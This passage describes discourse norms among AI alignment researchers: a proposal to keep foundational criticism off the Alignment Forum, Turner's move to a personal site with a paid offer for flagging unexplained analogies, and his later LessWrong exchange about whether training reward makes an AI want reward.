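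A forum can also decide where criticism of foundations belongs. In a discussion of a comment that moderators had moved off the Alignment Forum, one user observed that many alignment agendas look fundamentally flawed to people working on other agendas, and that changing someone's mind takes a very long conversation, while saying you aren't convinced takes only a sentence. The user thought that supporters of several agendas could share the forum only if everyone stopped sniping and had somewhere else to argue about foundations at length. Under such a rule, a critic could still say that CIRL was a dead end but would have to argue this at length, which would make a misreading easier to spot.

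Some researchers prefer to leave the forums. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*, Turner said that he would copy his writing to LessWrong but, with a few exceptions, would not read or answer comments there. He wrote that the site and parts of its community fell short of his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health. He still wanted to hear about his mistakes, so he invited emails and offered $50 to anyone who found an analogy in his recent writing without an explanation of why the two things should work alike. This offer is narrower than declaring Crocker's rules, and it pays critics for reading closely.

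Turner still says on his LessWrong profile that he doesn't use the site much, but in August 2026 he was commenting there about AI security and recruiting researchers to his team. He also returned to a well-known argument he had made in 2022, that rewarding an AI system during training need not make it want reward. When someone suggested that he was only making excuses for it, he told them to "go and read my actual piece". But he also wrote "Oops" and admitted he hadn't appreciated that a language model would learn about reward from its training text before any training by reward began.
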